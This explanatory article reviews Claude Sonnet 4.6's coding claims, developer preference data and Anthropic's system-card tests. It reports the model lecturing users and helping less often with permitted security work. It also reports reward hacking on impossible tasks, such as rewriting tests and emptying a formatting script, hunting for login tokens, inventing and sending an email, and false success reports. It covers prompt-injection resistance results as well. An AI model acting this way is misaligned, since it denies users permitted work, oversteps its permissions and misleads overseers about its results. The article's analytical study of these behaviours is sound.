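# Claude Sonnet 4.6: coding improvements and developer reception

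## What Sonnet 4.6 was and what Anthropic claimed about its coding

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on 17 February 2026. It could write and edit software, operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, and work through long documents and spreadsheets. Anthropic listed coding first among the skills it had upgraded and made the model the default on its Free and Pro plans.

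Anthropic sells its Claude models in lines that differ in price and ability. In early 2026, Haiku was the cheapest line, Sonnet was the middle one and Opus was the flagship. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded Sonnet 4.5 and came out twelve days after Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page in the model database of the research group Epoch AI.

Anthropic kept the price the same as Sonnet 4.5's, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*. A coding session in which the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would therefore cost $1.80 with Sonnet 4.6 and $3.00 with Opus 4.6, ignoring the discount for text the model has already read. Sonnet costs three-fifths as much as Opus whenever both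 use the same number of input and output tokens, though they may not.

The cheaper model was also somewhat weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, which reports the model's capability and safety tests, placed it generally below Opus 4.6, though close or level on several tests. It also said that Sonnet 4.6 was not a frontier model, meaning that it did not broadly advance the state of the art in the industry. The outside ranking in Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* fits that description. It placed the model fourth of 160 tracked models at release, three points behind Opus 4.6 on the group's overall index, and 55th of 242 later in the year.

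The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* that the model's reliable knowledge ran to August 2025, compared with May 2025 for the flagship, Opus 4.6. Those three months can matter to a programmer whose software libraries have since changed. However, Anthropic's own dates are hard to reconcile. The system card gives May 2025 as the end of the public web data, while later model documentation gives January 2026 as the end of the training data.

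### From request to finished edit

Anthropic's main evidence about coding came from Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a Claude model reads, edits and runs code in a developer's project. The developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent might run them, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. It uses the result of each step in the next. A long task can take dozens of steps, and the developer can interrupt at any point.

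The model can only produce text by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools such as a terminal and a file editor, passes back the results and ends the run. A run ordinarily ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a developer asks for a "like" button, and the model reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something it believes works. The developer then has to check whether the button does work, so it matters a great deal that the model's final message is honest.

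A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can handle at once. In Claude Code, the window has to hold the conversation, file contents, command output and any standing instructions. Sonnet 4.6 launched with a default limit of 200,000 input tokens and, as Willison pointed out, could accept up to a million in beta at a higher price. When a session nears the limit, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the session, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

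Two further settings affect how the model behaves. Effort sets how much work and thinking the model puts into a task. Higher effort gives more thorough answers, but Anthropic cautions that they take longer and use more tokens. Adaptive thinking lets the model decide when and how long to reason before acting. Previously, developers could only switch extended thinking, the model's longer reasoning, on or off. Sonnet 4.6 supported both arrangements, and *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Anthropic's documentation page for the model, lists high as the default effort. Anthropic said the model performed strongly at any effort, even with extended thinking off, and advised developers moving from Sonnet 4.5 to try the whole range. Two people who used Sonnet 4.6 may therefore have done so in rather different conditions, and a comparison that omits the effort level and the harness is hard to interpret.

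### The claims as statements that could be false

Anthropic ran its coding claims together in a few paragraphs of the launch announcement. Taken apart, they come to this:

- Sonnet 4.6 is more consistent than Sonnet 4.5.
- It is better at following instructions.
- It is less prone to overengineering, which means writing more code, options or structure than the task asked for, and also less prone to "laziness".
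- It makes fewer false claims of success, that is, reports that work is done or tests pass when they do not.
- It follows through more reliably on tasks with many steps.
- Its frontend output, the part of a website or application that people see and click on, is more polished and needs fewer rounds of correction.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users also found that the model read existing code more effectively before changing it and consolidated shared logic where earlier models had duplicated it.

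Nearly all of this was testimony from users and customers. The only figures Anthropic gave for the coding claims in the announcement's text were that users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 in roughly 70% of comparisons and to Opus 4.5 in 59%. These rates don't show which of the listed traits users were responding to, or whether each trait improved. The baseline is also a little unclear, because the remarks about overengineering, laziness and false claims of success come straight after the comparison with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic did not say whether they also apply to the comparison with Sonnet 4.5.

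Consistency is probably the vaguest item on the list, because Anthropic did not define it. It most naturally means that the same request produces work of about the same quality each time, which an average score cannot show. A model that solves each of 100 tasks in eight tries out of ten averages 80%, and so does a model that always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20. A developer can rely on the second model for 80 tasks but on the first for none. Showing consistency would require running the same tasks repeatedly under the same settings and publishing the spread of the results alongside the average.

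Instruction following is easier to measure. A tester can give the agent rules that anyone can check afterwards, such as using a particular library or leaving a certain file alone, and count the violations. Long sessions are harder to test fairly because Claude Code may drop an early rule when it summarises the conversation. If the model then breaks that rule hours later, the harness is at fault. A fair test would keep the rules in the standing instructions, or keep the sessions short enough that no summary is needed.

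Overengineering and laziness need to be measured on the same tasks, because a model that simply wrote less code would overengineer less but also leave more undone. Anthropic put "laziness" in quotation marks and didn't define it, but developers usually use the word when a model does less than they asked, for instance by leaving a stub where a function should be. The claim is interesting only if both faults declined together. Showing that would require going through the finished edits and counting both the additions nobody requested and the requested parts that are missing.

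False claims of success can be identified by comparing the model's closing message with what happened when somebody else ran the code. A model can only falsely claim success on a task it has failed, so a more capable model will make fewer such claims even if it is no more honest about its failures. Suppose an old model fails 40 tasks in 100 and misreports ten of them, while a new one fails 20 and misreports five. The developer sees half as many false reports, which is a real benefit, but each model misreports a quarter of its failures. When users say they saw fewer false claims, the cause could be greater capability or greater honesty. Telling the two apart requires knowing the share of failed tasks that each model reported as successes.

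The claim about follow-through is closely related to consistency, where a small change might feel large to users. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 61% of the time. Real agents do better than this because they run tests and repair some of their mistakes. Short tasks would still hardly reveal the difference, so it would help to test tasks of several lengths and record where each run stopped or dropped a requirement.

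The two habits that users noticed in Claude Code would be easy to check. Session logs record which files the model opened before its first edit, and ordinary software tools can find duplicated code.

Anthropic said that customers had "independently" described the model's visual output as more polished, with better layouts and animations. Independent reports carry some weight because the customers are less likely to be echoing each other, but these were early customers and Anthropic chose which comments to pass on. Frontend quality is partly a matter of taste, so the right evidence is a blind comparison in which people judge two pages without knowing which model made which. Anthropic also said that customers needed fewer rounds of iteration to reach production quality. This claim is more concrete, since a team could count the rounds if it settled beforehand who decides that a page is ready.

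On its page about the Sonnet line, *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, Anthropic claims that Sonnet 4.6 compresses coding projects of several days into hours and delivers production-ready solutions. This claim goes further than anything in the launch announcement's account of Claude Code. Supporting it would require timing projects, including the hours developers spend on review and repair.

### Where Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6

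Anthropic qualified these claims in the launch announcement, writing that Opus 4.6 remained the strongest option for work demanding the deepest reasoning, such as refactoring a codebase, coordinating several agents in one workflow, and problems where getting the answer "just right" is paramount. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. In a large project, the model must keep many files consistent with one another, and a mistake may surface only much later, in a part of the program that nobody meant to change.

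This limit is slightly at odds with the praise for consolidating shared logic, which is itself small-scale refactoring. The two are compatible if the limit applies to large jobs, such as restructuring a whole codebase, rather than to tidying up a repeated function during an edit. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code makes a similar distinction, with Sonnet for most coding tasks and Opus for complex architectural decisions.

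The recommendation also affects how much the comparison with Opus 4.5 shows. By 17 February, Opus 4.6 had replaced that model as the flagship, and the announcement gives no preference rate against Opus 4.6, the alternative a developer would have been considering. Anthropic therefore claimed that users preferred a mid-priced model to the previous flagship, while still recommending the current flagship for the hardest work. Developers also had a reason besides price to choose the cheaper model for simple jobs, since Anthropic had acknowledged twelve days earlier that Opus 4.6's longer deliberation could add cost and delay on simpler problems. It had suggested lowering the effort setting to medium when the model overthought a task.

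### The models that followed

Sonnet 4.6 was the newest Sonnet for a little over four months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Sonnet 5, is dated 30 June 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that the new model became the default for Free and Pro users the same day. Sonnet 5 cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic first presented this price as an introductory offer, then made it permanent on 10 August.

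Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* relays testers' comments that the new model finished complex tasks where previous Sonnet models would stop short, and that it checked its own output without being asked. Sonnet 4.6 may well have followed through better than Sonnet 4.5, but these testers evidently still saw room for improvement.

Sonnet 5.5 came out on 28 September 2026 at the same price per token as Sonnet 5. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) recommended it for well-scoped everyday tasks and Opus 5.5 for complex work requiring careful judgement, much the same division as in February. Developers could still use Sonnet 4.6 at its original price. Anthropic now classes Sonnet 4.6 as a legacy model and has said it will not retire the model before 17 February 2027.

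## How Claude Code users compared it with earlier models

Anthropic reported that in what it called "our early testing" in Claude Code, users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 roughly 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5 59% of the time. The second result is more surprising because Opus 4.5 was the previous flagship and still scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6 on two coding benchmarks. Either users were responding to something those benchmarks don't measure, or the way Anthropic ran the test favoured the newer model.

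### The reasons users gave

Users noticed the two editing habits when comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 4.5. Reading existing code before an edit can prevent bugs. Suppose a developer asks for the order date to appear on an invoice, and the project already has a function that converts stored times to the customer's time zone. A model that reads the neighbouring files first will find that function and use it, but one that goes straight to the invoice file will probably write its own date code, and a customer in Sydney may get an invoice with the wrong date. A quick test in the developer's own time zone would not catch the error.

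Merging duplicated logic has a similar benefit. Say a shop's basket and checkout pages each calculate shipping separately, and the developer wants free shipping above $50. If the new condition is pasted into both pages and somebody later raises the threshold to $60 in only one, the pages will show different shipping charges for some orders. Moving the calculation into one function that both pages call prevents this. Users said these habits made Sonnet 4.6 less frustrating over long sessions, which makes sense because every duplicate is another place where a later request can go wrong. A developer who wanted the smallest possible edit might still consider the merged function a drawback.

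The other reasons accompanied the comparison with Opus 4.5. The requests and faults below are invented.

| What users reported | Example request | The fault in question |
|---|---|---|
| Less overengineering | Rename the photos in this folder by date | The model also adds a settings file and support for cloud storage |
| Less "laziness" | Move all twelve tests to the new framework | It moves three and leaves a comment that the rest follow the same pattern |
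| Better instruction following | Read this spreadsheet without adding a library | It adds a library |
| Fewer false claims of success | Fix the login bug and run every test | It runs only the login tests and reports that everything passes |
| Fewer hallucinations (invented facts) | Fetch the customer's last payment | It calls a function that the payment library doesn't have |
| More consistent follow-through | Add phone numbers to user profiles | It changes the database and the form but forgets the profile page |

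### How such a test works

In the simplest comparison, a developer sends the same request to two models, compares the results and picks one. The software company Cognition built this into its code editor, Windsurf. *Windsurf Wave 14* explains that two agents work side by side, and the user can send follow-up messages to both or take each in a different direction. The user votes once one is clearly better.

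A tester can also assign each conversation to one model at random and ask the user for a rating. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues did this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025). Users could give up to five stars each time the agent stopped work, and the researchers compared the models' average ratings. Users didn't have to review two answers to the same request, so they could work as they normally would.

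A looser method is to let people use a new model for a few days and then ask whether they prefer it to the old one. Under that method, 59% would be the share of users who preferred the new model, not the share of comparisons it won.

Anthropic has not said which method it used. In its launch announcement, it gives no sample size or list of tasks, and doesn't say how it chose the users or whether they knew which model they had. Anthropic's system card has no section on the test, though it does give such details for GDPval-AA, an outside test of office work that also relies on preferences. Those comparisons were blind and covered 220 tasks. Anthropic does mention in the system card that it used unfinished versions of Sonnet 4.6 internally, mostly for ordinary engineering, but it doesn't connect this with the preference figures. The announcement refers to "developers with early access", who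 may have been customers, employees or both.

### What 70% and 59% amount to

A preference rate measures how often users prefer a model, but not how much better they find it. If Sonnet 4.6 wrote slightly tidier code in 59 comparisons and Opus 4.5 avoided a serious bug in the other 41, the rate would favour Sonnet 4.6, though most developers would be better off with Opus 4.5. The rate also depends on how ties are counted. If users had no preference in 100 of 200 comparisons and the tester dropped those, a model that won 59 of the remaining 100 would have a rate of 59%, even though users preferred it in only 29.5% of all comparisons.

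Public leaderboards usually turn preferences into ratings. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes, gives every model a score based on users' choices between pairs of outputs. The difference between two scores then predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, a preference rate *p* corresponds to a gap of

$$400 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

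An even split gives a gap of zero. A rate of 70% gives about 147 points, and 59% gives about 63.

Unlike percentages, these gaps can be added and subtracted. If Sonnet 4.6 was 147 points above Sonnet 4.5 and 63 above Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.5 was 84 points above Sonnet 4.5, and users should have preferred Opus 4.5 about 62% of the time. That is plausible for a flagship compared with a mid-priced model from the same period, so Anthropic's two rates are at least consistent with each other. The subtraction assumes that similar users did similar tasks in both comparisons.

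How far to trust the 59% depends heavily on the missing sample size. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the margin is about ±10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 49% to 69%, and a tie would still be possible. With 1,000 comparisons it is ±3 points, which puts the rate between 56% and 62% and the rating gap between roughly 42 and 85 points. Anthropic would have needed about 115 comparisons before a result of 59% ruled out an even split. The 70% is much safer, since even 100 comparisons would put the true rate between 61% and 79%.

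These margins rest on the optimistic assumption that every comparison is independent. If 20 developers made 50 comparisons each, the 1,000 votes would partly repeat the preferences of the same 20 people. If a tenth of the variation in votes also came from differences between developers, the sample would be equivalent to only about 170 independent votes, and the margin on the 59% would grow to more than ±7 points.

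In a real test of coding agents, Chen and colleagues had 150 ratings for each model, enough to estimate only that the difference in satisfaction between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, was between −4% and +12%. They narrowed the range to between 2% and 8% by training a separate model to predict ratings for sessions that users hadn't rated, then correcting its errors against the real ratings.

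### What could have tilted the result

A larger sample would not remove bias. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how early access worked for Opus 4.6. A small group of customers got the model days before release, knew what they were testing, and began with their hardest problems. An engineering lead at the app-building company Lovable compared the experience to Christmas. Another company, bolt.new, had its testers withhold their first impressions to avoid biasing each other, which was sensible but wouldn't correct for excitement they already shared. If the Claude Code test of Sonnet 4.6 was run similarly, users may have preferred the model partly because it was new.

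Testing a new model on the hardest problems first creates a subtler bias. A bolt.new developer gave Opus 4.6 a bug that the previous model had failed to fix in more than five attempts, and it found the cause on the first try. Opus 4.6 may well be the better model, but this could also happen with two equally good models. Suppose each fixes a certain kind of bug in three attempts out of ten. If a developer gives the new model only the bugs the old one failed to fix, it will fix about 30% of them, while the old model will have fixed none. A fair test would give both models new problems.

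People who get early access may also differ from other users. Reactions were more mixed in thezvi's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Gives You Flexibility*, a blog post that collected users' impressions after launch. One user thought the model was much better than Sonnet 4.5, but another found it more prone to careless mistakes, and a third called it "lazy as usual". These comments are too few to disprove the 70% preference rate, and that rate is consistent with many users being unhappy. But they suggest that the improvements were not obvious to everyone.

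Speed could have helped Sonnet 4.6 against Opus 4.5, because Sonnet models are generally faster. Shorter waits benefit users but aren't evidence of better code. Cognition subtitled its post on the first results of side-by-side voting in Windsurf "The People Want Speed". According to Plushcap's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, a summary of that post, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast beat larger models from the same families.

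Conversations in Windsurf's test averaged only three to six turns, according to Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*. If Anthropic's comparisons were as short, they would have provided little evidence about long sessions, where Anthropic reported less frustration. They would also have missed most of the harm from duplicated logic. In the shipping example, the developer who pasted the condition into both pages would still have been satisfied when the comparison ended.

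### Whether developers' preferences track correct code

The closest research suggests that people's preferences partly track whether code is correct. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored 31 models on whether their code passed tests and followed instructions that a program could check, such as a maximum line length. They compared both scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a public site where people had cast more than 800,000 votes on coding answers. A combination of the two scores matched the ratings better than either score alone. Instruction following was the better single predictor of people's votes on everyday programming tasks, while correctness was the better predictor on contest problems.

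This makes the Claude Code users' explanation more credible. One reason they gave for choosing Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.5 was better instruction following, which a benchmark based only on passing tests wouldn't measure. However, the study compared models' overall ratings, so it doesn't show how often individual voters picked the correct program.

Chen and colleagues studied a setting closer to Anthropic's, in which more than 15,000 people used a coding agent for their own work. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, yet users were nearly 8% less satisfied with it. Sessions with GPT-5 also had 16% fewer code pushes, in which the agent sends its changes to a shared repository. Across all sessions, though, the correlation between a user's rating and a code push was only 0.12. Satisfied users were slightly more likely to have code worth keeping, but a rating is weak evidence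 about any one session. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who gave ratings tended to send more messages.

CMU's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real World LLM Coding Abilities* reports that Copilot Arena, where developers choose between code suggestions inside their editor, also ranked models differently from static benchmarks. Such disagreements are hard to interpret. The best argument for taking Anthropic's result seriously is that developers working on real projects notice problems that a benchmark doesn't measure, like an edit that ignores the project's conventions or needs a lot of cleaning up. But developers also overlook problems that a benchmark would detect.

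A survey of 116 people in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) gives some idea of how much developers overlook. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 26.7% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, while 73.3% ran the code and looked at the output. About 99% had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The wrong date on the Sydney customer's invoice is the kind of mistake that would surface after the developer had voted.

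User reports are least reliable for false claims of success, because users can report only the ones they catch. Fewer reports could mean that Sonnet 4.6 made fewer false claims, or that its false claims were more convincing. In the system card's coding scenarios, which don't depend on what users notice, the model's gain over Sonnet 4.5 was smaller for honesty than for the other behaviours tested.

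### A blind comparison from outside Anthropic

Public votes in Code Arena offer a partial check on both of Anthropic's figures. Users request a website and choose between the results of two anonymous models, so novelty and brand loyalty should have little influence. CodeSOTA's *Live ELO Leaderboard*, a copy of the ratings from March 2026, put Sonnet 4.6 at 1521, Opus 4.5 with thinking enabled at 1489, and Sonnet 4.5 at 1386. The 135-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to a preference rate of about 69%, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. The 32-point lead over Opus 4.5 corresponds to about 55%, which is somewhat lower than Anthropic's 59% but still favors Sonnet 4.6.

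Voters judged finished websites built from short requests, not how the model handled existing code, and visual design was one of the strengths that early customers praised in Sonnet 4.6. The agreement therefore supports the users' overall ranking more than their reasons for it. The ratings also include a comparison missing from Anthropic's announcement, between Sonnet 4.6 and the current flagship, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was rated 1548, 27 points above Sonnet 4.6, which means voters would have preferred it about 54% of the time.

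## Tests of instruction following, checking and honesty in coding

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 describes tests that, unlike users' votes, directly score how the model worked. They check whether it read the relevant files, asked before deleting anything, and reported its results truthfully. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 on most of them. It improved least in honesty, and it still sometimes cheated or overstepped when it couldn't finish a task in the ordinary way.

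### Six behaviours in realistic coding tasks

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.6 on more than a hundred realistic agentic coding scenarios, covering six behaviours, that it had introduced with Opus 4.6. Because the scenarios already existed, Anthropic probably did not choose them to make Sonnet 4.6 look good.

| Behaviour | What the scenarios tested | Sonnet 4.6 against Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 against Opus 4.6 |
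|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Respecting the user's intent, following instructions thoroughly, handling ambiguity sensibly | Higher | Equal |
| Safety | Taking due care before destructive or irreversible actions | Higher | Higher |
| Verification | Reading files carefully and checking assumptions before acting | Clearly higher | Clearly higher |
| Efficiency | Exploring with a purpose instead of doing needless research | Higher | Higher |
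| Adaptability | Trying something different when an approach fails | Much higher | About equal |
| Honesty | Basing claims on what the tools returned, not inventing results | Slightly higher | Probably lower |

The last entry for honesty is an inference. Anthropic said Sonnet 4.6 was its strongest model, or tied for strongest, on the other five behaviours, but left honesty off that list.

The verification result best supports Claude Code users' reports that the model reads existing code before changing it. In these scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 consistently read files before editing them, read them again afterwards and ran the tests. It also found bugs that a project's existing tests had missed, such as truncated text, calculations that mixed levels of precision, and risky search-and-replace commands.

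Sonnet 4.6 changed course quickly when a command failed or a file was missing, but it tended to rely on misleading notes in the code. In one scenario, a file described as a "bug investigation" contained nonsensical conclusions, and the model accepted them without checking the code. Real projects contain many outdated comments and abandoned diagnoses, and a model that reads more files will come across more of them, so it also needs to check what it reads.

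In instruction following, Sonnet 4.6's weakness was that it occasionally lectured users who asked for something dangerous or merely suboptimal. Other models stated a concern and then did the work. Whether a developer minds will depend on the request. A warning about storing passwords unencrypted is useful, unlike a lecture about a harmless shortcut in a throwaway script.

The model may also have become more reluctant to help with legitimate security work. In a separate test, Anthropic gave models sensitive but permitted requests in Claude Code, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.6 helped 88.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Sonnet 4.5. The size of this drop is uncertain, because Anthropic later revised the test and measured 97.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

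Sonnet 4.6 had a related problem in the efficiency scenarios. It worked decisively on well-specified tasks and used few tool calls, but it sometimes investigated at length when the user had told it simply to act. A developer who asks the model to change a version number from 2.1 to 2.2 doesn't want it to study the release process first. This may be a side effect of better verification, since looking around before an edit can waste time even though it prevents bugs in other tasks.

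In this test, safety concerned commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder or overwriting a project's shared history. Sonnet 4.6 was more careful than both other models about raising concerns and asking for confirmation, and also when a scenario offered an easy shortcut.

The honesty result is the most relevant to users' reports of fewer false claims of success, but it supports them only modestly. Those reports may be due more to the model failing less often. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic noted that the model still invented minor facts in some agentic tests, though less often than earlier models. A review of its training found that unfinished versions most often went wrong by inventing tool results, ignoring or misdescribing tool failures, being overeager, or wavering between answers. The finished model presumably did these things less, but the first two faults would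 lead a model to report falsely that all tests pass.

Anthropic also ran the scenarios with a system prompt that stressed following instructions and checking in with the user. The prompt changed both Sonnet models' scores by about the same amount, so Sonnet 4.6's advantage came from its default behaviour rather than greater responsiveness to such prompts.

A broader audit also supports the claim about instruction following. Anthropic had another AI model invent situations and probe Sonnet 4.6 in about 3,280 sessions, covering many subjects besides coding. Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of any Claude model so far for not ignoring limits spelled out in the prompt. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and Anthropic thought Sonnet 4.6 could probably tell it was being tested more often than it said so. Anthropic judged that this was not hiding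 any important safety problem, partly because it had also reviewed real use.

None of the six behaviour scores measures overengineering or "laziness" separately. The efficiency score penalises needless research but not needless code, and the instruction-following score would combine unrequested additions with omissions.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Reward hacking means meeting the literal requirements of a task through a shortcut that defeats its purpose. For example, a developer might ask for code that passes a test, but the test contains a mistake, so no correct program could pass it. The model should tell the developer about the mistake. A model that cheats might rewrite the test, or write code that detects the test and returns the expected answer.

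Anthropic's impossible tasks have no honest solution, so a model can only admit that it can't solve them or cheat. An automated classifier flagged the runs in which the model cheated. Anthropic ran the tasks with and without a prompt telling the model not to cheat.

| Model | Cheated, no special prompt | Cheated, with a prompt against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 28% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
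| Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

Anthropic summed up the results as a modest improvement over Sonnet 4.5. That is true without a prompt against cheating, where the rate fell from 53% to 40%. With the prompt, the older model did better, at 20% against 28%. The prompt lowered Sonnet 4.5's rate by 33 percentage points and Sonnet 4.6's by 12. On these figures, a developer whose project instructions already included a rule against cheating would have had no reason to expect an improvement from switching.

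The differences between the two models could also be due to chance. Every rate in the table matches a count out of 40 after rounding. If Anthropic used 40 runs for each rate, Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 11 runs with the prompt and Sonnet 4.5 in eight. Without the prompt, the counts would be 16 and 21. Neither gap would be large enough to rule out that the models cheat equally often. Sonnet 4.5's drop from 21 to eight with the prompt is harder to attribute to chance.

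Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model, cheated least without a prompt, which suggests that a low cheating rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. Finding a workaround can take some skill, and a weaker model may stop trying sooner.

On a second set of coding tasks, which are solvable but tempt a model to cheat, Sonnet 4.6 never cheated, while Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 1% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in up to 6%. Most everyday requests also have an honest solution, but contradictory requirements and faulty tests are common enough in software for the impossible tasks to matter. Anthropic's audit found occasional cases in which Sonnet 4.6 wrote plainly unusable code to pass clearly faulty tests, without telling the user about the problem.

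### Unwanted initiative during Anthropic's own use

Late, unfinished versions of Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly when Anthropic used them for its own engineering work. A monitor based on Opus 4.5 checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, and Anthropic asked for reports of anything surprising or worrying.

In one case, the model got past a project's formatting checks by overwriting the script that ran them with an empty one, so the checks would have passed however the code was formatted. In another, when asked to fetch messages from the workplace chat service Slack, the model searched the file system for a way to obtain login tokens and looked for a key to decrypt stored cookies.

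Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.6 was pursuing any goal other than finishing its task. The worst examples of its behaviour were less concerning than those from Opus 4.6 at the same stage. Sonnet 4.6 might behave better, but Anthropic had also used it less, which gave it fewer chances to do something alarming.

A model could follow instructions better and also empty a script that nobody had asked it to touch, because a request usually names a goal and leaves most of the limits unsaid. A developer who wants a change to pass the formatting check wouldn't think to add that the check must still work afterwards. If a model becomes more determined to reach the stated goal, it will carry out more instructions in full, but it may also break more of the unstated limits.

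The two traits also tend to show up in different situations. Most instructions can be carried out as given, so the model only has to follow them. Unwanted initiative appears when the model meets an obstacle, such as a failing check or a missing password, and has to choose between stopping to ask and working around it. An average score for instruction following may include few such cases.

Even a low rate of overstepping adds up over a long task, as errors do. A model that oversteps once in every 500 actions will do so in nearly one in ten tasks of 50 actions.

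Anthropic found the same tension was stronger when Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer by mouse and keyboard, where it was substantially more overeager than earlier models. When asked to forward an email that didn't exist, for example, it occasionally wrote one using invented information and sent it. A system prompt discouraging such behaviour easily reduced it in Sonnet 4.6, but not in Opus 4.6.

Writing the limits down therefore helps, but results on the impossible tasks suggest it helps less in coding. A developer who needs the formatting script to stay unchanged would be safer removing the model's permission to edit it.

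### Resistance to instructions hidden in files

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, including other people's code and documentation. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that text, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from the user. A model that follows instructions closely therefore also needs to recognise which ones to ignore.

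Anthropic tested this with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks over repeated attempts. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and, for 200 attempts, the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attempt achieved. The safeguards are extra protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Conditions | Attempts | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
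|---|---|---|---|
| Extended thinking, no safeguards | 1 | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Extended thinking, no safeguards | 200 | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard thinking, no safeguards | 1 | 31.6% | 0.1% |
| Standard thinking, no safeguards | 200 | 87.5% | 7.5% |
| Extended thinking, safeguards | 1 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Extended thinking, safeguards | 200 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard thinking, safeguards | 1 | 1.7% | 0.04% |
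| Standard thinking, safeguards | 200 | 25.0% | 5.0% |

This is the largest improvement over Sonnet 4.5 in any of the coding behaviour tests. It is much too large to be due to chance and holds under every condition, but the zeros show only that this particular attacker failed.

Four months later, Anthropic published results from a stronger version of Shade. Without safeguards, 12.7% of its attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded with extended thinking on, and 45.3% with it off. The attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios with thinking and in all 40 without it. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the new attacker had trained against several models, including Sonnet 4.6. In a contest that hid the models' names, human experts succeeded in 3.3% of their attacks on Sonnet 4.6 in coding scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 was clearly harder to hijack than Sonnet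 4.5, but a developer could not safely assume that it would ignore every malicious instruction in an unfamiliar codebase.

### Tests by outsiders

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured instruction following with IFBench. According to its *IFBench Benchmark*, the test uses 58 kinds of constraint that a program can check, and they are meant to differ from the ones models usually encounter. Such a constraint might fix the number of sentences in an answer or the position of a certain word. *Claude 4.6 Sonnet*, a model page from MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, lists Sonnet 4.6's score as 41.2% in standard mode and 56.6% with extended thinking.

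The higher figure, 56.6%, was measured under favourable conditions. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort)* lists it as Artificial Analysis' result at the highest effort setting, and Artificial Analysis confirmed at launch that it had tested the model that way. Claude's default effort was one step lower. The 15-point gap between the two modes also does not fit well with Anthropic's statement that the model performed strongly even with extended thinking off. On this test, at least, a developer who turned thinking off to save time would have had a model that missed noticeably more instructions.

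Other companies' models did better on IFBench. The top score that Artificial Analysis later listed was 83.3%, by Grok 4.3. However, IFBench tests the form of written answers, and a model that is poor at counting sentences may still be good at leaving a file alone when told to. The scores also don't measure how much Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) directly compares Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 4.5 when instructions of different priority conflict, such as when an application's standing rules require one thing and a user's message asks for another. The researchers ran each test configuration five times. Sonnet 4.6 generally complied with the higher-priority instruction more often than Sonnet 4.5, by a small margin in some parts of the benchmark and a larger one in others. This independently supports Anthropic's claim, although the benchmark isn't specifically about editing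 code.

Two researchers used Sonnet 4.6 for actual programming. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) studied whether a more formal request makes an agent's work easier to review. He built a web application of about 600 lines and prepared ten tasks, which included fixing bugs, adding missing tests, tidying code and correcting documentation. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 worked through them in Claude Code in 64 runs, 42 of them with Sonnet 4.6.

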